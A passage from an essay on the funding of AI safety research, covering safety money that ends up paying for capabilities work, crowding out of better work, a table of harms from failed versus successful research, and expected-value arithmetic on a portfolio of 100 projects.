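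Ren and colleagues describe another way this can happen. Researchers have a reason to present capabilities work as safety work if that helps them win grants, and people tend to accept almost anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. Money meant for safety then pays for work companies would have funded anyway. Ren and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens.

Elsewhere in his series, Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy's early grants neglected a great deal of better work. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, nearly $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI. Ngo thinks MIRI's theoretical research deserved much more, though he acknowledges that he now does similar research. An early contributor to that theory commented that it has little connection with the AI systems companies are now developing. The grants clearly favoured some approaches, but it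 is much less clear that those approaches were worse.

Funders may also reward people for research that would have been better left unpublished. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague wrote that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of these ideas and went on with its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next few years, though its funding has since improved. Funders can't easily reward a group for ideas it kept to itself, so those who judge by visible results will tend to favour less cautious groups.

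Crowding out matters less if the weak work brings in people and money that would never have gone to the better work. An engineer who enjoys testing chatbots might have no interest in proving theorems. But even when money is plentiful, weak proposals take up funders' staff time, which is now Coefficient Giving's main constraint.

### Which harms depend on failure

| Harm | If the research fails | If the research succeeds |
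|---|---|---|
| Faster AI development | Possible, if a by-product is useful | Often more likely, because a working method improves products |
| False assurance | Likely if people believe the result | Less likely, but people may trust a partial success too much |
| A later and larger failure | Unlikely, unless people trust the measure anyway | Possible, because the measure lets AI become more powerful first |
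| Crowding out better work | Likely if the work attracts followers | Possible, but the benefits may outweigh it |

Critics of human feedback think it did harm because it worked so well, so it is a poor example of harm from failed research. Pointing out that most research fails doesn't answer their criticism, and the example doesn't show that failed projects are dangerous.

### One harmful project among many failures

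A failed project can't waste more than its budget, but the damage it does to others has no such limit. The portfolio of 100 projects in the discussion of failure rates cost $100 million and returned $220 million, although 95 of the projects returned nothing. If one of those 95 also did $150 million of damage, for example by convincing people that a dangerous system was safe, the portfolio would lose $30 million overall, even though its failure rate would still be 95 percent.

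The funder may not see the danger by looking at its own record. If each of the 100 projects independently has a 1 percent chance of doing $150 million of damage, the expected damage is $150 million, which is more than the portfolio's profit. Yet there is a 37 percent chance that none of the projects does any damage, and the funder would then have good reason to think its approach was sound.

Checking projects for side effects beforehand can be well worth the money. Suppose one project in the portfolio is certain to do the $150 million of damage, and a review costing $50,000 per project has a 50% chance of catching it. The reviews cost $5 million and prevent $75 million of expected damage, which turns the expected loss of $30 million into a profit of about $40 million. But if the reviewers also had a 20% chance of rejecting the project that returns $200 million, nearly all of that profit would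 disappear.
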